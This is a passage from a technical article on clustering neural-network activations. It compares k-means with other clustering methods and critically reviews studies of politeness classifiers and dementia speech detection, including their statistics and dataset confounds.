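With three clusters, s1 shares a cluster with s2, which is 1.41 away. The average distance from s1 is 6.07 to {s5, s6} and 6.78 to {s3, s4}, so $b$ is the smaller value, 6.07, and the silhouette of s1 is $(6.07 - 1.41)/6.07$, or 0.77. The table gives the results for the whole example.

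| Number of clusters | Lowest squared error | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7 | Not defined |
| 2 | 39.5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

Both measures point to three clusters. Grouping by strongest neuron gives a silhouette score of -0.32, because most of the sentences are closer to another group than to their own partner. When each vector is scaled to length 1, the silhouette score is highest with two clusters instead of three, at 0.53. The best number of clusters therefore depends on how the researcher prepared the vectors.

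The best number of clusters is rarely so clear with real activations. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports using an elbow curve to choose 1,000 clusters for token vectors and 50 for CLS vectors. But Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, found neither the elbow method nor the silhouette score reliable when they clustered about 210,000 word vectors. They chose 1,000 clusters by looking at cluster sizes, to avoid having many clusters with over 1,000 words or many with fewer than five distinct words.

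There may be no single correct number of clusters. Annotators read 279 of the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found and judged 87% of them meaningful. They also judged that 142 of the 187 clusters they checked for overlap could be combined with the closest cluster. For example, one cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and its neighbour held decimal numbers used for sums of money. Either one cluster or two could reasonably describe what BERT has learned about decimals.

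For sentences, it makes sense to try several values of $k$ and give more weight to patterns that recur across them. The values should usually be well below 1,000, since a collection has far fewer sentences than tokens and someone has to read the clusters.

### False groups and groups of similar size

K-means returns $k$ clusters even if the data has no separate groups. Suppose the sentences are spread evenly along a line from blunt to polite. K-means with two clusters cuts the line in the middle, and the average silhouette score is about 0.63, higher than the 0.53 for the two groups of scaled sentences above. Someone reading the clusters would rightly see a clear contrast between polite and blunt sentences, but the boundary would be arbitrary. A silhouette score therefore means little without a comparison to the score for similar data with no groups.

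K-means also favours clusters of similar size. Suppose 1,000 sentences follow a common pattern, and their activations vary along one direction in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Ten other sentences follow a rare pattern, 5 units from the centre of the common one. Giving the rare pattern its own cluster lowers the squared error by about

$$\frac{10 \times 1000}{10 + 1000} \times 5^2 \approx 248$$

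Splitting the common pattern in half lowers the total squared distance by about 637. With two clusters, k-means will therefore split the common pattern and leave the rare one inside a larger cluster. It would separate the rare sentences only if they were at least about 8 units away.

This matters because there are probably a few common sentence patterns and many rare ones, as there are with words. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the tenth about a tenth as often.

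Slabbert, Malan and Kamper tested k-means on data of this kind in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (June 2026). They cut 4.5 hours of recorded English into words and used a speech model's activations to get one vector per spoken word. They then asked for 8,372 clusters, the true number of distinct words. The real word counts fell steeply from common to rare, but the k-means clusters were all nearly the same size. Each cluster contained mostly similar-sounding words (a score of 88 out of 100), but k-means scattered recordings of the same word over many clusters (a score of 26 out of 100).

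The study used single spoken words, so its scores may not carry over to written sentences. But the tendency to form clusters of similar size should, because it comes from the squared error and not from the type of data.

### Alternatives to k-means

In a Gaussian mixture, each bell-shaped cloud has its own centre, shape and share of the data:

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

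Here $p(x)$ is the density of sentences at the point $x$, $\pi_j$ is the share of sentences in cluster $j$, $\mu_j$ is the cluster's centre, and $\Sigma_j$ is its covariance matrix, which gives its width and tilt. Fitting alternates between two steps, much as in k-means, but each sentence can belong partly to several clusters. A sentence that contains both thanks and a request might belong 60% to one cluster and 40% to another. According to *Clustering*, a guide to the scikit-learn programming library, k-means is the special case in which all clusters have the same covariance.

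This flexibility requires estimating many more numbers. With 768 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has 295,296 separate values for each cluster, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand sentences. With 50 dimensions it has 1,275, which is a good reason to compress the vectors first, as Aharoni and Goldberg did.

Agglomerative clustering is the tree-building hierarchical method from the NETtalk study. Under Ward's criterion, it always chooses the merge that raises the squared error least. Merging clusters $A$ and $B$, with centroids $c_A$ and $c_B$, raises it by

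$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A| + |B|}\, \lVert c_A - c_B \rVert^2$$

In the example, the merging criterion is 1 for each of the merges that form {s1, s2}, {s3, s4} and {s5, s6}, then jumps to 36.5 for the next merge, which suggests stopping at three clusters. The method has no random starts, and the researcher can look at coarser or finer clusters in the tree without running it again.

Ward's criterion uses the same squared error as k-means, so it also tends to produce compact clusters of fairly similar size. Average linkage merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, and allows cluster sizes to vary more.

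The main drawback of agglomerative clustering is memory, because it usually needs the distance between every pair of points. Dalvi and colleagues put the requirement at about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors. But the requirement grows with the square of the number of points, so 10,000 sentences would need only about 1 GB. (Leader clustering reduces the number of points beforehand by merging close neighbours.)

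Graph clustering also works from pairs. Slabbert and colleagues linked two recordings if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above a threshold, then divided the network of links into communities. They looked for the division with the highest value of

$$Q = \sum_{p,q} (s_{p,q} - \gamma)\,\delta(c_p, c_q)$$

where $s_{p,q}$ is the weight of the link between recordings $p$ and $q$, and $\delta(c_p, c_q)$ is 1 if they are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The constant $\gamma$ is a charge for each pair placed together, so raising it gives smaller and more uniform communities.

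Density-based methods such as DBSCAN and HDBSCAN group points that lie in dense regions and leave the rest unassigned. With DBSCAN, the researcher sets a radius and the minimum number of points that must lie within it to form a cluster, and the number of clusters follows from these settings. In the example, a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of two points give the same three pairs as k-means.

Adding a seventh sentence at (0, 0, 20) shows the difference. DBSCAN leaves it out and keeps the three pairs. The lowest-error k-means solution with three clusters gives the new sentence its own cluster and merges two of the pairs. This is a strong argument for density-based methods when many sentences fit no pattern. However, a suitable radius is hard to find in high-dimensional data, where most distances are similar. The scikit-learn guide also lists these methods as not designed for new data, which makes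 it harder to check a cluster on held-out sentences.

### How the algorithms compare on real activations

Slabbert and colleagues ran several algorithms on the same spoken-word vectors. Scores in the table are out of 100, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Method | Similar sounds within each cluster | Same word kept together | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 87.9 | 26.1 | 40.3 |
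| Gaussian mixture | 88.7 | 31.9 | 46.9 |
| Agglomerative, average linkage | 91.3 | 52.7 | 66.8 |
| Graph clustering | 90.4 | 54.2 | 67.9 |

The methods that work from pairs kept the same word together about twice as well as k-means, and their cluster sizes were much closer to the real word counts. They also beat k-means on Afrikaans and French. The mixture model did only slightly better than k-means, but it used the same round shape for every cluster, so this was a weak test of mixture models in general.

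Studies of text models disagree about which algorithm is better. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) compared k-means with Ward's method on 245,000 word vectors from a BERT model trained to label parts of speech. Each method produced 600 clusters. At least 95% of the words had the same part of speech in 60.2% of the k-means clusters and 47.8% of the Ward's method clusters. K-means also used less memory, handling 906,000 words in about 14 GB, while Ward's method needed 450 GB for 245,000.

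This measure favours k-means, however, because it doesn't penalise spreading one part of speech over many clusters. Slabbert and colleagues also found that k-means clusters were fairly consistent internally, and saw the weakness only when they checked whether occurrences of the same word stayed in the same cluster.

In *To Word Senses and Beyond*, Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024) used a score that penalises both splitting and mixing. They clustered 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns using vectors from BERT Large, then compared the clusters with the meanings in WordNet, a lexical database. When they clustered all the occurrences at once, agglomerative clustering scored 0.60 and k-means 0.56. K-means did worse because it mixed nouns with different meanings, as we would expect if it merges rare meanings to even out cluster sizes.

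When Liétard and colleagues clustered the occurrences of each noun separately, k-means scored 0.71 and agglomerative clustering 0.67. Their results are therefore less uniform than their conclusions that agglomerative clustering consistently performs best and that the vectors do not form the round clusters k-means assumes.

Yu and colleagues also found that neither hierarchical clustering nor k-means was consistently better. They removed a cluster's direction from the model's final activations and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, hierarchical clusters had the larger effect in five and k-means clusters in three, with one tie. K-means was much faster, taking about 7 minutes on 500,000 tokens, while hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours on 100,000.

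Agglomerative clustering is practical for a few thousand sentences and is probably the better first choice at that scale, especially with average linkage if the patterns are likely to be uneven. For millions of tokens, k-means is often the only practical option of the two. When using k-means, it is safer to ask for more clusters than the number of patterns expected and then merge clusters whose sentences read alike, because a reader can easily notice that two clusters both contain thanks but may never find ten unusual sentences in a cluster of a thousand.

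## What a politeness classifier learned

Aubakirova and Bansal trained their network on requests that other researchers had already analysed for politeness strategies, so they could compare the network's clusters with an existing list. They then added the patterns missing from that list to an older classifier to see whether it improved.

### The requests and the hand-made features

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues collected requests from two online communities for *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (2013). Wikipedia editors ask each other for help or explanations on public talk pages. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, ask for more detail in comments on other people's posts. Every request in the study has two sentences, the second of which is a question.

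Paid online workers rated 4,353 of the Wikipedia requests and 6,604 from Stack Exchange. Five people rated each request, treating it as an email from a co-worker and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". The researchers converted each person's ratings to a common scale and averaged the five. The scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and polite requests have positive scores.

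The raters agreed mainly on the most and least polite requests. All five agreed on which side of the scale a Wikipedia request belonged for 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite quarter, but for only 8% and 3% of the two middle quarters. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore built their classifier from the two outer quarters, which gave 1,089 polite and 1,089 impolite requests. The 2016 network learned from the same requests, so its clusters can only show what separates clearly polite requests from clearly impolite ones.

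The 2013 study also defined 20 features, most of them based on linguistic theories of politeness. A program looked for each one using word lists and a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The table lists nine of the features, with the average score of the Wikipedia requests that contain each one.

| Strategy | Example | Average politeness | Share in the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 | 78% |
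| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 | 70% |
| "Please" within a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could you" or "would you" | "Could/Would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Greeting | "Hey, I just tried to" | 0.43 | 45% |
| Negative words | "If you're going to accuse me" | -0.13 | 22% |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | -0.27 | 15% |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | -0.30 | 22% |
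| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | -0.43 | 9% |

The two rows for "please" show why counting words is not enough. The word usually softens a question but often makes a command sound sharper.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues gave these features, along with counts of individual words, to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. It labelled 83.8% of Wikipedia requests correctly, compared with 79.8% using the word counts alone. New human raters matched the original labels 86.7% of the time. When the researchers trained the SVM on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, the features raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 67.5%, while human raters reached 80.9%.

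### What the clusters contained

Aubakirova and Bansal shuffled the Wikipedia requests and divided them into 1,523 for training, 218 for choosing settings such as the number of filters, and 436 for testing. The network had only 225 neurons, so a person could read the top requests for every one. The researchers grouped only the training and settings requests, each by the neuron it activated most strongly, so the test requests did not influence the patterns they found.

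Many clusters matched strategies on the 2013 list. One contained deference, such as "hey, good work on the new pages", and another contained direct questions, such as "what level warning is appropriate?" Others contained thanks, greetings, positive words, and requests with "would you" or "could you". The network had learned these strategies from the labels alone, which is good evidence that the method can find real patterns. But the published examples cover only about seven of the 20 strategies. Apologising, which had a fairly high score of 0.36 in 2013, has no cluster of its own among them, although "sorry to bother you" appears in an example of a greeting.

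Other clusters seemed to extend the known strategies. Aubakirova and Bansal report a general cluster for gratitude and another for the exact words "thanks for", which they describe as a special shade of gratitude. The published examples don't separate the two very well. "Thanks for the heads up" and "thanks for help!" both come from the general cluster, so the two neurons may be partial duplicates.

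The cluster for "could you" and "would you" also contained "do you mind having another look?" and requests such as "can you delete it again, please?" In the 2013 list, "can you" is a separate, nearly neutral strategy with a score of 0.09. Aubakirova and Bansal suggest that a later "please" makes "can you" work like "could you", and that the neuron detects the combination.

A single neuron in this network can't detect that combination in their examples, because its activation comes from one window of at most five words. In "can you delete it again, please?", "can" and "please" are too far apart to fit in one window, and the same is true of the other two examples. The neuron more likely responds to "can you" or the final "please" on its own, because each resembles part of "could you please". This would fit the finding by Jacovi and colleagues that one filter often responds to several families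 of phrases. The network could still combine the two cues in its last layer, which adds up evidence from all 225 neurons.

Two patterns were new, and both were associated with impolite requests. The first was indefinite pronouns, such as "something" and "anyone". Examples include "am i missing something here?" and "was it something i said?" Three of the four published examples contain "something", so the neuron may respond mainly to that word rather than to indefinite pronouns in general.

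The second new pattern was unusual punctuation. One neuron responded to repeated question marks, as in "now???" and "helllo?????", and another to an ellipsis, as in "Indeed ... the trolls just keep coming." Every request in the data ends with a question, so a single question mark is almost useless for predicting politeness. Repeated question marks often express impatience, but the 2013 features could not represent them.

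Aubakirova and Bansal describe about ten clusters. They don't report how many of the 225 neurons showed no recognisable pattern, or how many shared the same pattern. So the examples show that some neurons respond to recognisable strategies, but we can't tell whether this is typical of the network.

### Evidence from saliency and word embeddings

The saliency heatmaps also support both new patterns. In one request that the network correctly labelled impolite, the words "why would you" had the most influence, and "somebody" had a fairly large influence too. In another, the heatmap emphasized the last two words of "am I missing something". Repeated question marks were influential in a third, while the single question mark in a polite request had almost no effect.

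Unlike the clusters, the heatmaps also showed that "help" was the most influential word in "could you please help?", ahead of the recognised politeness markers. Aubakirova and Bansal suggest that asking for help reduces the social distance between editors.

There are only nine heatmaps, all for requests that the network classified correctly. They show only the size of the gradient, so they don't indicate whether a word makes the request seem more or less polite. The supplement also gives the wrong 2013 score for greetings. It uses 0.87, which is the score for gratitude, to explain why "hi" had more influence than "please" in one request. Greetings scored 0.43, slightly below the 0.49 for "please", so the scores don't explain the difference.

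Aubakirova and Bansal also used PCA to plot the embeddings of twelve chosen words in two dimensions, before and after training. The positive words "hi", "appreciate" and "great" moved closer together, and "thanks" took a separate position on the positive side. "Please" moved away from the positive words, which fits its mixed role in the 2013 data. "Something" was near "why" and "what", two words typical of direct questions.

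The plot is consistent with the clusters, but it is weaker evidence than the heatmaps. A two-dimensional plot shows only part of the distance between 300-dimensional embeddings, and a plot of different words might have looked less tidy. All three analyses describe the same trained network. Their agreement makes it more likely that this network used the patterns, but a network trained on other requests might not use them.

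### Adding the new patterns to the old classifier

Most studies of this kind end with a list of clusters, but Aubakirova and Bansal also asked why the network was more accurate than the 2013 classifier. If the network did better partly because it had learned patterns missing from the older classifier's 20 features, adding them should make that classifier more accurate. Because this prediction could have failed, it tests the explanation better than reading more examples would.

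They first rebuilt the 2013 classifier on their own split of the data. They then added one feature for indefinite pronouns and one for punctuation, and deleted the five features for first- and second-person pronouns because these had contributed less to the activations and saliency scores than the new pronoun pattern.

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Individual words only | 80.9% | 64.6% |
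| Words and the 2013 features | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| With the new features, without the old pronoun features | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| Neural network | 85.8% | 66.4% |

The revised classifier closed 1.2 points of the 3.2-point gap between the older classifier and the network on Wikipedia, and 0.5 points of the 1.2-point gap on Stack Exchange. Aubakirova and Bansal conclude that the new patterns partly explain the network's success.

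The improvement is small, however, and the new patterns account for only some of it. Aubakirova and Bansal attribute about half of the total gain to deleting the old pronoun features. The two new features therefore add about 0.6 points on Wikipedia, or two or three of the 436 test requests. Deleting features can help a classifier with so few training examples because the classifier then has fewer chances to learn accidental associations, so the gain from deletion doesn't show that the network had discovered something new.

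The whole gain of 1.2 points is only about five requests. We can estimate the uncertainty in a single accuracy with the standard error, for which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of test items. For an accuracy of 82.6% on 436 requests, the standard error is 1.8 points. If the researchers had drawn another 436 requests of the same kind, the accuracy could easily have changed by more than the reported gain.

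This comparison is a little too strict, because both versions of the classifier labelled the same requests. A set with many difficult requests would lower both accuracies, so the difference between them varies less than either accuracy alone. Miller therefore recommends comparing two models item by item.

The usual way to do this for two classifiers is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes. The test uses only the items that one classifier got right and the other got wrong. If the two classifiers are equally good, each of these items is as likely to favour one as the other.

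In the best case, the revised classifier corrected five requests and made no new mistakes. Five coin tosses all land the same way with probability

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If it instead corrected eight requests and got three new ones wrong, the net gain would still be five, but the probability of a difference at least that large would be 0.23. Aubakirova and Bansal report neither these counts nor a significance test.

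Even the accuracy gap that the new features are meant to explain is uncertain. The network made about 62 errors on the Wikipedia test set and the older classifier about 76. This difference is significant under McNemar's test only if the two classifiers shared at least about 44 of those errors. They may well have, since some requests are hard for any classifier, but the published figures don't show how many they shared.

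The new features may still be useful, because a small test set can miss a real improvement. Card and colleagues estimated how large an improvement had to be on several language benchmarks for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It had to be about 1.6 points with 1,725 test items and 5.3 points with 147. A study with 436 requests would probably miss a true gain of 1.2 points. The gain on Stack Exchange is some further evidence that the features help, but it is only 0.5 points.

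Differences in evaluation can also matter as much as the new features. The original 2013 classifier had already reached 83.8% on Wikipedia without those features, because the researchers tested each request with a classifier trained on all the others. Aubakirova and Bansal trained theirs on 70% of the requests, since retraining a neural network thousands of times would have been too slow.

A more convincing experiment would have added the two features without deleting any others, repeated the comparison over many random splits of the data, and tried two arbitrary patterns of similar frequency as a control. The published result is only weak evidence that the network learned useful new patterns.

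### An error in the politeness scores

Aubakirova and Bansal also calculated the two 2013 measures for their new patterns. They report an average politeness of -0.13 for indefinite pronouns, with 39% in the top quartile, and an average of -0.71 for punctuation, with 62% in the top quartile. The two punctuation figures are very hard to reconcile.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues define the top quartile as the 25% of requests with the highest politeness scores. In a random sample, 25% of requests would fall in the top quartile, and a higher share means more politeness. All six strategies with a negative score in their table have shares between 9% and 22%. Punctuation has a lower score than any of them, so its share should be very small.

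A rough calculation shows how large the problem is. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, the top quartile starts at about 0.47. With 62% of the punctuation requests above that level, the other 38% would need an average of at most

$$\frac{-0.71 - 0.62 \times 0.47}{0.38} \approx -2.6$$

to bring the overall average down to -0.71. That is nearly four standard deviations below the average request, which is not believable for more than a third of the group.

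Most likely, 62% is the share in the bottom quartile, the least polite 25% of requests. The same mistake would also explain the figure for indefinite pronouns. They have the same average score as the 2013 feature for negative words, -0.13, but the reported share of requests in the top quartile is 39% for indefinite pronouns and only 22% for negative words. Aubakirova and Bansal's conference version has the same figures, so this was not just a slip in an early draft.

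The finding that both patterns go with impolite requests still holds despite the error, because the average scores are negative. But the error undermines the claim that punctuation is among the top three strategies, after gratitude and deference, since that ranking would compare shares from opposite ends of the scale. It also weakens one reason for deleting the old pronoun features, which was that they had lower top-quartile shares than indefinite pronouns.

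### A network that could use distant words

Two years later, Niu and Bansal (2018) needed a politeness classifier for training chatbots, so in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* they improved the network by adding a recurrent layer before the filters. This layer read each request in both directions, so each word's vector could include information from words far outside a five-word window. A filter could then, in principle, detect "can you" followed much later by "please".

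The new network's accuracy on Wikipedia was 85.0%, slightly below the earlier network's 85.8%, but on Stack Exchange accuracy rose from 66.4% to 70.2%. This 3.8-point gain suggests that relations between distant words help with requests from an unfamiliar source. An earlier change that included the two patterns found by clustering had raised accuracy on Stack Exchange by only 0.5 points. Niu and Bansal didn't cluster the new network's activations, so we don't know which longer patterns it learned. They also compared it with the version of the feature-based classifier that scored 82.6% and left out the version with the discovered features.

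### Clustering the different uses of a word

Aljanaideh, Fosler-Lussier and de Marneffe (2020) later used clustering to study politeness through words in context. In *Contextualized Embeddings for Enriching Linguistic Analyses on Politeness*, they took one word at a time and clustered its occurrences in the Wikipedia training requests. For each occurrence, they averaged the word's vectors from the last six layers of BERT-base. These vectors depend on the surrounding text, so "please" has different vectors in a command and in a friendly question.

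Their algorithm also uses the politeness labels. It picks two occurrences as centroids, assigns every other occurrence to the nearer one, and checks how well the split separates polite from impolite requests. It tries all possible pairs, or a random 20,000 for very common words, and keeps the split with the highest information gain:

$$IG = H(P) - \sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{|C_i|}{|P|}\, H(C_i)$$

Here $P$ is the original group, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two new groups, and $H$ is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how mixed they are. With two labels, $H$ is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all the labels are the same. If a word occurs in ten polite and ten impolite requests, a split that separates them perfectly has a gain of 1, and one that leaves both groups evenly mixed has a gain of 0. The algorithm then splits each new group the same way, up to four times in a row for the most common words.

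For "please", Aljanaideh and colleagues describe three clusters. One has 11 occurrences, all in impolite requests and typically at the start of a command. Another has 52, all in polite requests such as "Can you please return to that discussion". Both fit the 2013 finding about the word's position. The third has 20 occurrences, 65% of them in impolite requests, and includes "Would you please stop?" Here "please" is mid-sentence, a position the 2013 features treat as polite.

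BERT can separate such cases because a word's vector also carries information from the previous sentence. One occurrence of "can you please tell us" is in the third cluster, apparently because it follows an irritated question about whether someone was "hot-headed". The convolutional network had no neuron that could connect the two sentences.

The purity of these clusters is misleading, however, because the algorithm searches for splits that match the labels. A word with 80 occurrences has 3,160 possible pairs of centroids, and some will produce a fairly pure split by luck. Requests that the algorithm had not used provide better evidence. When Aljanaideh and colleagues assigned words in those requests to the nearest cluster, the cluster's majority label was correct 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 67% for words linked to known politeness strategies, and 67%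 and 83% for the first two "please" clusters. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the third "please" cluster, although that cluster is the new finding.

The clusters for "something" and "?" included the two impolite patterns from the 2016 study. This overlap is useful support because a different model and algorithm produced the clusters. But the requests came from the same Wikipedia data, so the overlap doesn't show that the patterns occur elsewhere.

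Aljanaideh and colleagues also used the clusters as features for an SVM, replacing each word with the number of its nearest cluster. The SVM reached 84.1% on Wikipedia, compared with 82.2% for a classifier that used words and the 2013 features. On Stack Exchange it did worse, reaching 63.1% compared with 67.2%. The finer clusters probably captured habits specific to Wikipedia discussions. The other classifier's 67.2% is two points higher than Aubakirova and Bansal's result for essentially the same features, and that difference is four times the gain they reported on Stack Exchange.

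### Clustering thanks, apologies and other speech acts

*Speech Act Patterns for Improving Generalizability of Explainable Politeness Detection Models* (Aljanaideh, 2025) clustered phrases by speech act to find patterns that carry over better. A speech act is something a writer does with words, such as thanking, apologising or hedging. GPT-4 marked every word, phrase or sentence that performed one of ten such acts. Aljanaideh then averaged the BERT vectors of the words in each marked piece and applied the 2020 algorithm to each act separately.

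Activation clustering can group phrases that share no words, such as "I am sorry" and "apologies". It can also separate apologies by tone. One cluster contains 17 apologies, mostly from polite requests. Another contains only four, mostly from impolite requests. One of these is "I should not have used rollback", after which the writer blames the other editor. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast is plausible.

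The clusters for gratitude are closer to the 2016 result. One has 80 items, all from polite requests, in which writers name what they are grateful for, as in "Thanks for your help". The other has 33 items in which writers just say "Thanks", and 82% of the requests are polite. The difference gives some support to the idea that "thanks for" is a distinct form of gratitude, which the examples from the 2016 network left in doubt.

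Speech-act clusters alone predicted politeness poorly, with about 76% accuracy on Wikipedia and under 60% on Stack Exchange. Combined with the word clusters and individual words, they reached 71.3% on Stack Exchange, 4.1 points above the best earlier classifier of this kind in the comparison. Accuracy on Wikipedia was 82.7%, below the 85.1% reached with word clusters and the 2013 features. Aljanaideh tried several combinations of features with two types of classifier, so the best of these scores probably overstate accuracy a little.

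GPT-4's labels are another source of error. In a manual check of about 100 marked pieces, 83% had the right label, and the most common mistake was labelling a direct question or a complaint as a hedge. The ten categories come from the 2013 strategies, so the method can find new ways of thanking or apologising, but it has no category for a pattern like repeated question marks.

Both later methods cluster words or phrases instead of whole requests, using vectors from a version of BERT not trained to judge politeness. The algorithm uses the labels only when choosing how to split the vectors. The clusters therefore show which uses of a word tend to occur in polite or impolite requests, but not which patterns a politeness classifier has learned to use. In the 2016 study, the labels shaped the neurons during training, so a cluster was evidence about the classifier.

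Both studies also trained BERT itself to classify the requests. It reached 89.1% accuracy on Wikipedia and 75.5% on Stack Exchange, much higher than any classifier built from clusters. Neither study clustered the activations of this trained model, although doing so would have been the closest successor to the 2016 experiment.

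## Clusters in dementia speech and harassment reports

Two 2018 studies, one on dementia speech and one on harassment reports, grouped sentences with k-means and described clusters that are easy to interpret. But some of the dementia clusters probably reflect how researchers conducted the interviews.

### The dementia transcripts

DementiaBank is a public collection of recorded and transcribed interviews. Karlekar and colleagues took transcripts from 208 people with dementia and 104 healthy controls and split them into 14,362 utterances, which are roughly sentences. They gave each utterance its speaker's label, so an "okay" from a person with dementia counted as an example of dementia speech. People with dementia produced 79.8% of the utterances, so a classifier that labeled every utterance "dementia" would be right 79.8% of the time.

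The paper's best network, a CNN-LSTM, began with filters over windows of three to six words, much like the politeness network. It passed the full sequence of filter values to an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, instead of max-pooling them, so an activation could depend on words far apart in the sentence. The network reached 84.9% accuracy from the words alone and 91.1% when it also received part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on).

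Despite these accuracies, performance on healthy speech was poor. Karlekar and colleagues say that the 91.1% network labelled almost all the dementia utterances correctly and made more errors on the controls. Their test set was a tenth of the data, or about 1,436 utterances, of which about 290 came from controls. The network made about 128 errors, so if nearly all of them were on controls, it got around four in ten control utterances wrong.

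In *Enriching Neural Models with Targeted Features for Dementia Detection*, Di Palo and Parde (2019) criticised the study for reporting only accuracy on such unbalanced data. They retrained the same design on whole interviews and got 83.8% accuracy, but always answering "dementia" would have given about 83.1%. On average, the network misclassified about 16 of the 22 controls in the test set.

### Clusters that may reflect the interview

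Karlekar and colleagues describe three kinds of cluster and match them to known features of dementia speech. One cluster contains short answers such as "okay", "yes" and "fine". Another contains requests for clarification, such as "Did I say facts?" and "Did I say elephant?" In several others, utterances start with an interjection such as "oh" or "well".

The interviews included several tasks. In the Cookie Theft task, people described a drawing of a kitchen where children steal cookies while their mother washes dishes. In others, they retold a story, made up sentences, or named as many words of a certain kind as they could. According to TalkBank, which hosts the collection, only the picture task has transcripts from controls, so any sign of another task identifies the speaker as a patient.

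This probably explains the clarification cluster. The word-naming task asks for animals and for words beginning with F, so people who asked "Did I say elephant?" or "Did I say facts?" were very likely checking whether they had already given that word. Healthy people might ask the same thing, but the data doesn't include healthy people doing this task. One example from the interjection clusters, "So all the words that you can...", also sounds like someone repeating the task's instructions.

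We can estimate how much this could have helped the network. *Beyond Individual Features* counts 309 picture descriptions from people with dementia and 243 from controls. Karlekar and colleagues had the same 243 control transcripts but 1,017 from patients, so about 70% of the patients' transcripts must come from the other tasks. If transcripts from all tasks have about the same number of utterances, roughly 8,000 of the 14,362 utterances come from tasks with no controls. A network that labelled all of those correctly by recognising the task could reach 84.9% overall with an accuracy on the picture task of only

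$$\frac{0.849 \times 14{,}362 - 8{,}000}{14{,}362 - 8{,}000} \approx 66\%$$

Always answering "dementia" on the picture task would be right about 55% of the time. A later paper, *Augmenting BERT Carefully with Underrepresented Linguistic Features* (Balagopalan and Novikova, 2020), also classified single utterances but used only the picture task, because only patients had done the others. Consistent with the 55% estimate, a version of BERT trained on these utterances reached 71%, well below the 84.9% of the older and simpler network.

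The short answers may partly reflect the interviewers. *Is There Anything Else?* (2025) found that interviewers in this collection spoke an average of 6.1 times per picture description with patients and 3.2 times with controls. Each prompt invites a "yes" or an "okay". Karlekar and colleagues also split the transcripts wherever the interviewer interrupted, so more interruptions would produce shorter utterances. Interviewers may well have prompted patients more because patients said less, in which case short answers are still a sign of dementia, but we can't tell from the cluster which explanation is right.

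A collection from Wisconsin, in which interviewers spoke about equally often to both groups, gives some reason to doubt the interjections too. Its dementia group used slightly fewer interjections per description than the controls (1.5 compared with 1.9), whereas DementiaBank patients used more than their controls (6.2 compared with 5.2). The contrast is weak evidence because the Wisconsin labels come from scores on a word-naming test, not a diagnosis.

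### Summarising a cluster by its parts of speech

Aubakirova and Bansal looked for patterns by reading the sentences in each cluster. Karlekar and colleagues tried to automate this. They counted the part-of-speech tags in each cluster, divided each count by the cluster's total number of tags, and listed the four most common. The table gives their results for four clusters from the picture task. (A determiner is a word like "the" or "a", and a present participle is a form like "drying".)

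| Cluster | Most common | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | Noun 0.15 | Determiner 0.13 | Present participle 0.07 | Participle 0.05 |
| Control 2 | Noun 0.13 | Determiner 0.13 | Participle 0.09 | Present participle 0.09 |
| Control 3 | Noun 0.15 | Determiner 0.13 | Participle 0.10 | Present participle 0.10 |
| Dementia | Noun 0.20 | Determiner 0.14 | Adjective 0.05 | Adverb 0.04 |

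Karlekar and colleagues conclude that the dementia cluster has more adjectives and adverbs. The lists don't establish this, because they show only the four most common tags in each cluster. In the second control cluster, the fourth tag makes up 9% of the tags, so adjectives could make up almost 9% without being listed, which would be more than the 5% in the dementia cluster.

The lists do support a contrast in participles, which have rates of 0.05 to 0.10 in the control clusters and can't be above about 0.04 in the dementia cluster. Participles are common in descriptions of what is happening in the picture, such as "she's drying dishes", so the control clusters may contain more descriptions of actions.

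Nouns and determiners lead every list because they are common in almost any description of a picture. A more useful summary would compare each tag's rate in the cluster with its rate in all the utterances:

$$r(t, C) = \frac{p(t \mid C)}{p(t)}$$

Here $p(t \mid C)$ is the share of tags in cluster $C$ that are of type $t$, and $p(t)$ is the share in all utterances from the same task. A ratio of 1 means the tag is as common in the cluster as in all the task's utterances. The rate for determiners is 0.13 or 0.14 in all four clusters, so it barely helps to distinguish them.

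Karlekar and colleagues don't give the overall rates, but we can estimate them from the average word counts in *Is There Anything Else?*, which cover 396 picture descriptions from the same collection.

| Tag | Rate in the dementia cluster | Estimated overall rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.20 | 0.188 | 1.1 |
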